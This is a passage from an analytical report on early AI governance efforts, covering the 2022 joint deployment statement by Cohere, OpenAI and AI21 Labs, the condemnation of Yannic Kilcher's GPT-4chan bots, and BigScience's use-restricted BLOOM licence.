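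The change was consistent with the joint statement, which lists approval only as something that enforcement "may include". But the recommendation was a weak constraint if OpenAI could stop requiring approval within five months and still be following it. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has again required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, and for national-security and law-enforcement uses.

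### Fixing and documenting the model

The companies' next recommendation was to "mitigate unintentional harm" by evaluating models thoroughly, reducing bias in the training data, and using techniques such as learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. An outsider with an API account can test what the model produces but can't see the training data or any evaluations the company kept private. OpenAI had conceded in March that it filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project, a fact customers would have struggled to discover on their own.

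Companies already had a commercial reason to do some of this work. OpenAI had fine-tuned its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions, and it reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. It acknowledged that safety and sales would not always coincide. Its example was fully automated copywriting, which could help the people selling the copy but make online information worse for everyone else. The joint statement offers no guidance for such cases.

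The companies also recommended documenting a model's known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code, and including safety advice for particular uses. Outsiders can check whether this documentation exists, but not whether a company left out weaknesses it knew about. The Partnership had the same worry about authors describing the risks of their own papers.

### Collaboration and labour

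The statement listed three practices under "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders". One was to build diverse teams and seek broad input. The companies set no numerical targets and named no groups to consult, so almost any developer could probably claim to have done this.

The statement also recommended publishing lessons about safety and misuse. OpenAI's March post shows how useful this can be. The company had capped the length of GPT-3's output because it feared people would use the model to write long disinformation articles, but a pilot showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. Cohere or AI21 could have saved months by reading this. Still, each company would choose which lessons to publish, and outsiders would not know what it had left out. OpenAI had written in March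 that it was exploring ways to share safety incident statistics that year, but the joint statement does not mention them.

The last practice was to treat all labour in the supply chain "with respect". Models and safety filters depend on data labellers, who read and tag text so that software can learn from the tags. Under the statement, a company should set high standards for its own reviewers and hold its vendors to "well-specified standards", for instance by making sure labellers can opt out of a task. The companies deserve some credit for including these workers in a statement about misuse and bias. They did not mention pay, however, and outsiders could rarely check whether the other standards were met because OpenAI, for one, does not disclose which labelling firms it uses.

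### The data labellers in Kenya

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, revealed how some of OpenAI's labellers had been working. It drew on hundreds of pages of leaked internal records and interviews with four workers. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, an outsourcing firm, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The labels helped train a filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT.

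Around three dozen people did the work in Kenya. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. All four interviewees said that what they read had mentally scarred them and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed parts of this account, saying that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour and see licensed therapists individually.

The work could not have breached the joint statement of June 2022, because Sama had decided to cancel the contracts in February and delivered its last labels in March. But the case is a good test of the labour clause, because OpenAI described arrangements very similar to the ones it later recommended. It told Perrigo that it had understood that workers "could opt out of any work without penalization", and that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental-health support. A company that relies on its vendor's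 assurances can sincerely believe it is following the clause while labellers are miserable. To address this, the companies would have needed to recommend inspections, or at least independent interviews with workers.

OpenAI knew before the June statement that labelling could be harmful. In a footnote to its March post, it called protecting the mental health of people who label toxic data "an industry-wide challenge". More than three years later, outsiders still could not check how OpenAI treated these workers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 index, lists labellers' pay, location and protections as "Not disclosed".

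### Practices written for an API

The three companies acknowledged that their advice came from providing models through an API, but hoped it would be useful "regardless of release strategy", including for open-source models. OpenAI had been more cautious in March, when it wrote that its lessons were most relevant to others who used APIs, and that it was not suggesting everyone should take the same approach.

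A developer that releases open weights can still follow most of the practices. It can evaluate the model, document its flaws, publish what it learns, treat its labellers decently and list forbidden uses in the licence.

Developers who release model weights openly could adopt the statement's rules against misuse, but very few of its suggested means of enforcing them. Rate limits, application approval and monitoring all require a company to control access to the model, and a content filter works only until the user removes it.

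The companies did not conclude that responsible developers should withhold powerful models' weights, or that open models need other safeguards, though readers could draw either conclusion. All three companies later released models with open weights. Cohere released Command R in 2024, OpenAI released open weights in 2025, and AI21's Jamba 1.6, the flagship model it submitted to the 2025 index, also had open weights.

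### What the companies left out

Liang and his Stanford colleagues had divided release decisions into what to release, to whom, when and how. The joint statement is almost entirely about how to run a model that a company has already decided to offer. It does not address when a model is ready or whether to publish its weights. The companies recommended "comprehensive model evaluation" without naming any result that should delay a launch. Under these recommendations, a company could discover that its model was very good at writing scams, document this as a known weakness, ban scams in its terms and still launch the model.

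The companies also did not provide for outside review or attach consequences to ignoring their advice. They did not suggest that anyone report serious incidents to a regulator or to each other. That omission is partly excusable because there was no obvious body to receive such reports in June 2022, but the companies could have agreed to tell one another about customers they had banned for fraud.

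### Five supportive comments

OpenAI's page includes comments from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CSET and Liang under the heading "Support from other organizations". In these comments, none of the five commits to following the practices.

Anthropic called the joint recommendations "an important step" in reducing harm. Google affirmed the importance of strategies for analysing models and training data, and praised a thoughtful step by "these AI providers", a phrase that excludes Google. At the time, Google offered outsiders only papers on its largest models and had no customers using them whom it could monitor. Microsoft came closest to accepting a duty when it wrote that "we must continue to collaborate as an industry", but it did not name anything it would do. John Bansemer of CSET welcomed "these and other efforts". CSET wrote on its website that it "shows support" for the statement, as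 did the other four commenters.

Liang's comment was the most critical. He commended the companies for outlining "high-level principles", but said they had written them from the perspective of model developers. He wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help develop detailed principles and community norms. He referred to the Stanford post and wrote that what matters is "not just the end result but the legitimacy of the process".

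As with release decisions, he was concerned about who made the rules. Three companies had written the rules for selling their own products, and the people those products would affect had no formal part in writing them. For example, a labeller involved in drafting the labour clause might have asked about pay.

EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience, the three developers that the Stanford researchers had classed as broadly open, do not appear on the page. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs did not say whether they had invited them, so their absence is not evidence that they refused. But the lack of endorsements from the developers most committed to openness weakens the claim that the practices suit any release strategy. Meta would have been an obvious developer to ask, since it had begun sharing OPT-175B only a month earlier.

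### Updates, new members and later scores

The promised updates do not seem to have appeared. In August 2026 OpenAI's page still labelled the practices preliminary and listed the same three companies. AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models* still contained the promise of updates in April 2025. Other organisations could email to take part, but there is no public record of any joining as an author. Meanwhile, OpenAI revised its own usage policies many times.

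*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) cites the joint statement, as do *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). These citations are evidence that people in AI policy read the statement, but they reveal little about whether companies followed it.

The October 2023 edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives a better idea of what the three companies were showing outsiders sixteen months later. These are the percentages of available points they received in four relevant areas, with the average for all ten companies in the index:

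| Area | OpenAI | Cohere | AI21 Labs | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | 80% | 40% | 20% | 44% |
| Risks | 57% | 29% | 29% | 24% |
| Mitigations | 60% | 20% | 0% | 26% |
| Data labour | 14% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The index measures disclosure, so a zero for labour does not mean a company treated its labellers badly. But two of the seven practices were to document weaknesses and publish lessons, and on this evidence only OpenAI was clearly ahead of the field. Cohere and AI21 scored below average in every area except risks. BigScience's BLOOMZ had the highest score for data labour, 86%, but scored zero for risks and mitigations.

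AI21's total score on the index rose from 25 out of 100 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, while OpenAI's fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Cohere declined to take part in the 2025 edition. Most of the index's questions changed that year, so the totals are only roughly comparable. AI21, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM were the only four of the 13 companies that evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Anthropic and IBM had not written the statement. These results show little sign that a shared commitment was moving the three companies towards a common standard.

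### The value of a common text

Even so, the statement was probably worth publishing. It appears to be the first public agreement among competing sellers of large language models on how to run their services. Such an agreement can ease the competitive problem that the Partnership had described. Spammers turned away by OpenAI alone can go to Cohere, but if all three companies turn them away, none gains business by being lax, at least until another company enters the market.

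The companies were also specific in places. They named spam, fraud and astroturfing, and listed a few tools that other providers could copy. A start-up with no policy staff could have used the statement as a first draft of its own policy. Critics could also judge OpenAI's treatment of labellers by a standard that OpenAI itself had published. The statement was an early example of a joint pledge by rival companies. Companies later made fuller ones, including voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023.

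The main objection to the joint statement is that OpenAI, at least, was already following most of its recommendations. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that, in voluntary governance in general, willing companies that formalise their existing practice produce "a floor that binds only the signatories".

### Whether it bound its authors

In their joint statement, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs recommended practices to providers of language models but did not promise to follow them. Their only definite commitment was to update the text.

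Only the duty to publish terms of use was clear enough for an outsider to say confidently that a company had breached it. Nobody had the job of checking the other practices, and the companies set no penalty for neglecting them. By contrast, OpenAI could inspect how customers used its model and cut off those who broke the rules. The first two practices therefore helped to create binding rules for customers, which the companies could change whenever they liked.

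The companies addressed the statement to every organisation that developed or deployed a large language model, but they had no influence over any that disagreed. A developer that had posted its model's weights could not have enforced the usage rules even if it wanted to.

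## The condemnation of GPT-4chan, June 2022

On 3 June 2022, the day after Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published their joint statement, the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher posted a video about what he called "the most horrible model on the internet". He had trained a language model on a hateful message board and secretly let it post there. Many AI researchers were appalled, and their response shows how much a community norm could achieve against someone who didn't share it.

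### Bots on a message board

Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on a public dataset of about 134.5 million posts. The posts came from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racism and antisemitism are routine. In Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, pointed out that GPT-3's guardrails would have prevented him from using that model to build such a bot. OpenAI could also have cut off a customer who tried. EleutherAI had no such control over GPT-J, because anyone could download the weights.

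Mellor (2022), in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'*, reports that Kilcher's ten bots posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods and accounted for about a tenth of the posts on the board. Some users suspected the posts were the work of a government agent or a team of people. Blank posts eventually revealed the bots. Real users often post a picture with no text, and the bots copied this habit but could not attach pictures. Kilcher had not told anyone on the board that they were talking to a machine, and users kept accusing one another of being bots after he withdrew his.

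### Four days at Hugging Face

Kilcher put the weights on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for anyone to download, and published code for running the model on a server. He did not release the code for the bots. The documentation warned that the model would very likely produce hate speech and strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits.

In *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model's page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model post so much unfiltered text. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, replied that there was nothing wrong with building and testing such a model, but she objected to letting everyone download it. She noted that medical databases often require researchers to describe their project and sign an agreement before they get any data, and that one also requires them to pass a course in research ethics. She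 wanted Hugging Face to do something similar.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But after much internal debate, the company decided to keep the model up if the documentation and video clearly warned about its problems and the widget for trying it on the website was disabled. Delangue thought researchers could learn from the model. One user replied that the widget was the lesser danger, since anyone with the weights could generate posts in bulk. Several users asked him to take the model down at least until Hugging Face could restrict access.

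The company rushed out a first version of such a feature, called gating, on 7 June and soon afterwards blocked all downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022), and several had posted copies elsewhere. One user offered a link to a copy in the thread where others had asked for the model's removal.

Hugging Face could have acted sooner. Oakden-Rayner alerted one of its researchers on 3 June, and the model had passed 1,000 downloads by 6 June, so most of the downloads took place while the company was still deciding what to do. Kilcher also contacted Hugging Face before he released the model. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee, wrote afterwards that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait until it had stronger guardrails.

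### The open letter

Percy Liang and Rob Reich, who had proposed a review board for foundation models in May, published an open letter on 21 June, two weeks after Hugging Face introduced gating. Liang and Reich (2022) began by admitting that AI researchers "currently lack community norms" for developing and deploying such models responsibly. They thought researchers should still condemn clear cases of irresponsibility, and that GPT-4chan was one.

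The signatories distinguished training the model from deploying it. They could imagine a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. But Kilcher had used his model to post over 30,000 messages without disclosing that a bot wrote them. They wrote that this decision "does not meet any test of reasonableness" and that his actions deserved censure.

By 5 July the letter had 360 signatories, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau of Meta, Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Cohere's chief executive Aidan Gomez, and many people from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft. Such broad agreement was unusual in a field that had quarrelled over GPT-2. Liang and Reich probably got it by choosing an easy case, since few researchers would defend secretly flooding a forum with racist posts.

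The letter was much less helpful on how developers should release models, a question the Stanford post had raised a month earlier. Liang and Reich condemned the use of the bots and did not mention Hugging Face or the downloads. The letter left unclear whether its signatories would object to someone who trained a similar model and posted the weights without running any bots.

### Kilcher's defence

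Kilcher's main defence was that nobody could show any harm. He asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete instance of harm that people could not have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He told Vice that critics used "harm" like a magic word, and that the model was too erratic for targeted campaigns. He added that he was a YouTuber playing a prank, not an academic.

Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind, replied that the bots had obviously added to the board's echo chamber and might have pushed somebody "over the edge". Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, thought the demand for an example missed the point because the harm was foreseeable. Keyes said people shouldn't have to wait for the first parolee to start a fire before calling it stupid to throw gas-station cards over a prison wall.

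Kilcher's comparison with older models is an argument about marginal risk, and it is stronger for the weights than for the bots. The dataset and GPT-J were already public, so someone with the right skills could have built the same model. Kurenkov accepted that the data was public but argued that Kilcher had completed the first few steps for a programmer who knew little about AI. Kilcher answered that writing the bots was the hard part and that most websites would block them anyway. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that the weights added some risk but probably not much.

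The bots are harder to defend. Kilcher himself sent the messages to real people, and whether he could have insulted them with cruder software makes no difference to them. Oakden-Rayner said that many teenagers used the forum and that no ethics board would have allowed the experiment. These critics didn't identify a victim, but the users were anonymous and nobody followed up with them, so any harm to them would probably have gone unnoticed.

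Kilcher also claimed in the video that training on 4chan made a model more truthful, because GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 and GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Kurenkov's explanation was that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version because they had learned the misconceptions. Further training on almost anything could make a model forget some of them and bring its score closer to chance. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) still counts the result as a legitimate contribution because it exposed a weak benchmark. Kilcher could have shown this without running the bots or releasing the weights publicly.

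### Whether the letter had the right target

Some people who disapproved of what Kilcher had done also objected to the letter. Dustin Tran of Google Brain, quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, opposed the model's unrestricted deployment but thought that a letter condemning "a single independent researcher" seemed like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". He thought there must be more civil and practical approaches.

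Annette Vee, of the University of Pittsburgh, questioned whether "the AI community" existed. In her view, a few hundred credentialed researchers, mostly from established institutions, were addressing thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who used free tools. She also asked whether others deserved censure, including OpenAI for developing powerful language models, Hugging Face for supporting open work on them, and the researchers who had collected the 4chan posts. Antonis Papasavva, lead author on the paper that released those posts, signed the letter.

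Kilcher alone had decided to run the bots, so the complaint that Liang and Reich singled out an individual and spared companies is weak with regard to the deception. The nearest corporate example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. But Tay was openly a chatbot, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours, according to The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022).

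The complaint is stronger when applied to distribution. Hugging Face had hosted the model for days and defended doing so, and Liang and Reich could have criticised it for that. Employees of large companies also had less to lose by signing a letter about a stranger's prank than by signing one about their own employer's releases.

The letter imposed no formal penalty. Kilcher had worked outside any institution, so no ethics board had authority over him. His video had about 143,000 views within days, much of his audience approved, and he joked on Twitter that he had "Rick rolled" the AI ethics people. Condemnation can be good publicity for someone who makes videos. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse for speaking up, and Kilcher condemned the abuse. The criticism may still have had some effect on him, since he told The Verge on 8 June, almost two weeks before the letter, that he would put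 his time into projects with a more positive outcome for the community.

### Hosting platforms as enforcers

Unlike the signatories, Hugging Face could block a model without anyone's agreement, including the uploader's. But it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

A later case shows the same limit on a larger scale. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that imitate real people. Users had made many of these models to produce pornography without the subjects' consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, often under names like "Test model". A separate website let people identify these models. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions. Its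 policy banned sexual content made without consent, but not models of real people as such.

By 2023 Hugging Face had set out what it might do about a model that users flagged as high risk. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists increasingly strict options: making the model less visible, asking its owner to gate it or make it private, and disabling access. The company decides case by case, which lets it consider context but makes its decisions hard to predict. It once removed models that imitated the Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

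Hugging Face's rules were firmer by 2026. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the company's terms, shows that Hugging Face can remove content and suspend or close accounts. The restricted categories, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, include content "promoting discrimination or hate speech". Much of GPT-4chan's output would plainly qualify. The policy leaves Hugging Face to judge whether model weights that produce hate speech only on request also count as promoting it.

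Training on 4chan is evidently still acceptable. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray announced two newer models on Hugging Face, trained mostly on posts from 2023, and the listing was still up in June 2026. These models are a milder case than Kilcher's because v2ray excluded /pol/ and told users to moderate the output before posting it.

In November 2025, Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance (eSafety, 2025). Account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The new duty does not cover hate speech in general, so it would not have applied to most of GPT-4chan's output.

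### The letter and the host against the four tests

Liang and Reich could not point to any written rule that Kilcher had broken. The three companies' statement came out the day before his video, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, described its practices that month as "far from binding". A licence that forbade such uses, like the one BigScience was about to attach to BLOOM, would have given critics a specific rule to cite. Hugging Face's current policy is clearer than anything available in 2022, though it is still vague about models.

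Outsiders judged Kilcher's conduct only because he had made a video about it. People on the board had noticed something odd but had not discovered who was responsible. A norm that depends on offenders disclosing what they did will miss anyone who wants to do harm quietly. Hugging Face can at least look at what people upload, but it hosts over 2 million models, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, and relies partly on users to report the bad ones.

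The letter's signatories could only withdraw their respect for Kilcher, but Hugging Face could stop distributing his work. It stopped distributing the model but apparently left his account in place, since his Hugging Face profile page, *Yannic Kilcher*, was still up in April 2025 and still listed gpt-4chan.

Hugging Face's rules also cover more people than the letter does, because they apply to everyone who uses the site, whatever they think of AI ethics. But they apply only on the site, so a developer who expects a ban can post the weights somewhere else, as people did with GPT-4chan within days.

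## BigScience's licence with use restrictions, 2022

BigScience's licence for its language model, BLOOM, is dated 19 May 2022, two weeks before Kilcher posted his video. BLOOM has 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3. The licence lets anyone download and adapt the model but forbids 13 kinds of use. BigScience wrote its norms into a legal document, whereas the Partnership on AI, the Stanford researchers and the three companies had only made recommendations.

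### The charter

BigScience was a year-long workshop of more than 1,000 researchers. They wrote an ethical charter from the bottom up, and experts in ethics and law revised it. Any member could object to a value they didn't share. *BigScience* (2022), a case study of the project, reports that the charter shaped both data collection and the training of BLOOM.

The charter's values include openness, reproducibility, inclusivity and responsibility. In it, BigScience promised to release the model openly, "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model", but did not name any risk that would stop a release. Because misuse was hard to predict, the charter referred readers to the licence and to the model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limits.

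Two of these values conflicted. BigScience wanted outsiders to examine BLOOM, which favoured open weights, but it also wanted to limit misuse. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) explains that the group first considered a non-commercial licence. It dropped this idea because "commercial" was hard to define and often had little to do with harm. For example, a harassment campaign may earn nothing, while a translation service for small shops can make money without hurting anyone. BigScience decided to forbid particular uses instead.

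### Turning guidelines into licence terms

The approach came from *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that ethical guidelines are hard to enforce, whereas software owners already set conditions of use through licences and can sue people who break them. Danish Contractor, who was at IBM Research in 2020, later worked on BigScience's licence.

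Contractor and colleagues showed how to turn an ethical guideline into a licence clause. The Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, opposes systems that spread lies or propaganda. Their corresponding clause has the user promise not to spread such material with the software, and to take countermeasures if they discover that the software is spreading it by accident. They also wrote clauses for models that are merely unreliable, including one that forbids using a weather model outside the northeastern United States, where its training data came from.

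They knew that such clauses could fail. An existing licence for JSON, a common data format, says that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", and most users can convince themselves that they comply.

Their sample licence let the owner respond to a violation by ending the licence, demanding the return or destruction of every copy, and posting a notice of the violation online for a year. BigScience left these penalties out. Its licence grants an "irrevocable" right to copy BLOOM, subject to the other terms, and no clause ends that right if someone misuses the model.

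### How BLOOM's licence works

ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022) reproduces the full text (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License). Users may not, among other things:

- spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
- publish text without making clear that a machine generated it
- harass or impersonate people
- provide medical advice or interpret medical results
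- make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights
- predict for the police or the courts whether someone will commit a crime

The second item alone would have ruled out bots like Kilcher's.

The restrictions also apply to anything people build from BLOOM. For example, a company that fine-tunes BLOOM to handle tenants' letters and sells the result to landlords can charge what it likes, but it must give each landlord a copy of the licence and include the restrictions in the contract. A landlord who then lets the model end tenancies with no human involved would break the terms. The company would have the same duties if it kept the model on its own servers and sold access, or if it trained a new model to imitate BLOOM's output. Some open-source licences similarly require anyone who shares a modified program to share it on the original terms.

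In August 2022 BigScience and the RAIL Initiative, the group that promotes these licences, published OpenRAIL-M, a version that can be used for any model. They described it in the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. The developers of Stable Diffusion had already adapted BLOOM's licence for their image generator. They removed the restrictions on undisclosed machine-made content and on impersonation, according to the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, although their model can produce convincing fake photographs.

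Kilcher proposed another version, OpenRAIL++-M, which leaves the list of forbidden uses blank for each developer to fill in. It also drops the requirement that users make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of a model. BigScience had meant this requirement for emergencies, such as a serious flaw, but some users feared it would force them to adopt worse versions.

### The quarrel over "open"

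The Open Source Initiative's widely accepted definition of open source doesn't allow a licence to forbid the use of software in a particular field. BLOOM's licence does this, and GitLab (2023) called the "open" in OpenRAIL misleading. The RAIL Initiative concedes that OpenRAIL licences are not open source, but still calls them open because anyone may use, sell and adapt the model for any purpose the licence doesn't forbid. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* reports a suggestion to call such models "responsible source".

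A programmer who uses open-source software knows in advance that every purpose is allowed. But if a licence restricts use, a company's lawyers have to examine the terms, as Contractor and colleagues acknowledged. Developers also cannot add such restrictions to software under the GPL version 3, a popular open-source licence that forbids extra conditions.

Restrictions can also hinder work that most people would want to allow. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, where yjernite invited comments, one researcher objected to the rule on disclosing machine-generated text. The researcher worked on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking prose, which might one day help people evade censorship. Labelling the prose as machine-written would defeat the purpose. A BigScience member promised to discuss the point with colleagues.

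The RAIL Initiative generally advises people with a harmless but forbidden use to ask the licensor for permission. This is reasonable if the licensor is a company they can contact, but harder with BLOOM, whose licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a workshop that was already winding down in June 2022.

### Who can enforce the terms

Some of the restrictions are vague. The ban on medical advice presumably covers selling BLOOM as a doctor, but it's unclear whether it also covers a chatbot telling someone with a cold to rest.

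BLOOM's licence and OpenRAIL-M both require anyone who passes the model on to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision". In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) asks who is supposed to enforce it. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass him. He couldn't tell from the text whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company had to.

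Mitchell also said that a stronger licence would require companies to enforce the terms against their own users and report suspected violations to the original developer, and would let victims sue. He suspected that the existing text was partly a way for developers to express concern.

The RAIL Initiative says that enforcement is up to each licensor, and that the restrictions deter misuse even when they aren't enforced, because they always could be. The threat of enforcement probably deters a bank, whose lawyers read licences and want to avoid lawsuits, but an anonymous harasser has much less reason to fear it.

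The licence's legal basis is uncertain too. Open-source licences rest on copyright, since copying a program without permission is illegal. But copyright requires a human author, and a computer sets a model's weights during training. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that there is no settled precedent but think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright. If they don't, a licensor would have to rely on contract law and show that the user had agreed to the terms. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

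No court is known to have enforced a use restriction of this kind. In May 2025, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues noted in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that such clauses had not been "tested in court", and argued that developers urgently needed better ways to find violations.

### Finding violations

Users run BLOOM on their own machines, where BigScience can't see what they do with it. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but had no practical way to switch off downloaded copies. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find restricted code in a product, but they may not show how people use it.

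The RAIL Initiative advises developers to contact the offender first, then ask the hosting platform to remove the model, and go to court only as a last resort. Asking the platform makes sense when someone has uploaded a modified model without the required restrictions, because anyone can see that the restrictions are missing.

In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the models and datasets behind 12,180 software projects. They found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the supply chains, although the most common conflicts involved missing licences or ordinary open-source terms. They reported 60 conflicts to the developers, who confirmed 11 and had fixed eight by the time of writing. Six of the confirmed cases involved licences written for AI, including OpenRAIL++. Outsiders can therefore check whether developers pass on the use restrictions,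 and some developers correct a breach once someone points it out. These checks don't help to catch a person who uses a private copy for fraud.

### The spread of such licences

RAIL licences spread quickly at first. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted them among the models on Hugging Face that stated a licence:

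| Date | Models under RAIL licences | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

These numbers overstate how many developers chose the restrictions. Image generators were the most common type of model under RAIL licences because of Stable Diffusion, whose licence required anyone who shared a modified version to keep its terms. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licences by downloads instead, RAIL fell from second place to fourth.

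According to McDuff and colleagues, the share had halved to 12.1% by May 2025, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. Almost 650,000 models stated a licence by then, so 12.1% corresponds to about 79,000 models, nearly twice as many as 16 months earlier.

Use restrictions also apply to only a minority of the most popular models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions, and another 3.4%, all from Google's Gemma family, had a separate use policy.

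Leading developers differ on whether to restrict the use of their open models:

- **DeepSeek** restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 in 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions (McDuff and colleagues).
- **Google** attached a prohibited-use policy to Gemma 2, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) records. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists a Gemma 4 model under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence.
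- **Alibaba** uses Apache 2.0 for Qwen3.5 models. It has also announced a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found no mention of it in the licences or model cards, and argue that Apache 2.0 leaves little room for such a policy anyway.
- **Meta** kept an acceptable-use policy in the licence for Llama 3.1.

The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 combines the two approaches. Its weights are under Apache 2.0, but people who download them from Hugging Face must first accept a use policy (*Apertus 1.5* (2026)). The site records their acceptance, which is better evidence of agreement than a link would be. But Apache 2.0 lets downloaders pass the weights on to others who have never seen the policy.

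### What the licence left to the developer

BLOOM's licence places duties on users and on companies that build on the model. It did not limit BigScience's own decision to publish the weights, so publishing them would not have breached the licence however dangerous BLOOM had turned out to be.

If anything, such licences make release easier. McDuff and colleagues point out that developers who can't afford a custom legal agreement often have to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing it at all. A ready-made licence gives them a third option, which is an improvement if they would otherwise have released the model without restrictions. But the licence may also reassure developers into releasing a dangerous model they would have kept private, without stopping anyone from misusing it.

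The licence sets fairly clear rules for users, at least on disclosing machine-written text and passing on the restrictions. It is much weaker on checking compliance, because the licensor, though independent of the user, usually can't see what the user is doing, and nobody is assigned to monitor use. A breach could in principle lead to a lawsuit, a more serious threat than the disapproval Kilcher faced, but it's hard to say how serious without any known case.

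The licence binds more people than most contracts do because its restrictions pass to each new recipient of the model. But they apply only to BLOOM and models derived from it, so anyone who wants to do something the licence forbids can use an Apache-licensed model instead. Developers can just as easily avoid the restrictions by choosing another licence for their models, as DeepSeek did with R1.

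## Asilomar and biosafety committees as models

BigScience's licence gave users duties but made nobody responsible for checking compliance. Biologists had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and agreed to postpone the riskiest experiments. Within two years, a US government funder turned their voluntary pause into rules that universities had to follow or risk losing grants. Both Sara Jordan, a public-administration scholar at Virginia Tech, and the Partnership on AI later borrowed from those rules.

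### A voluntary pause

The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to work with DNA that combined genes from different organisms, including a tumour virus. A colleague worried that this DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg paused the work because he could not be sure he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973, another group, which included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had given *E. coli* a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline.

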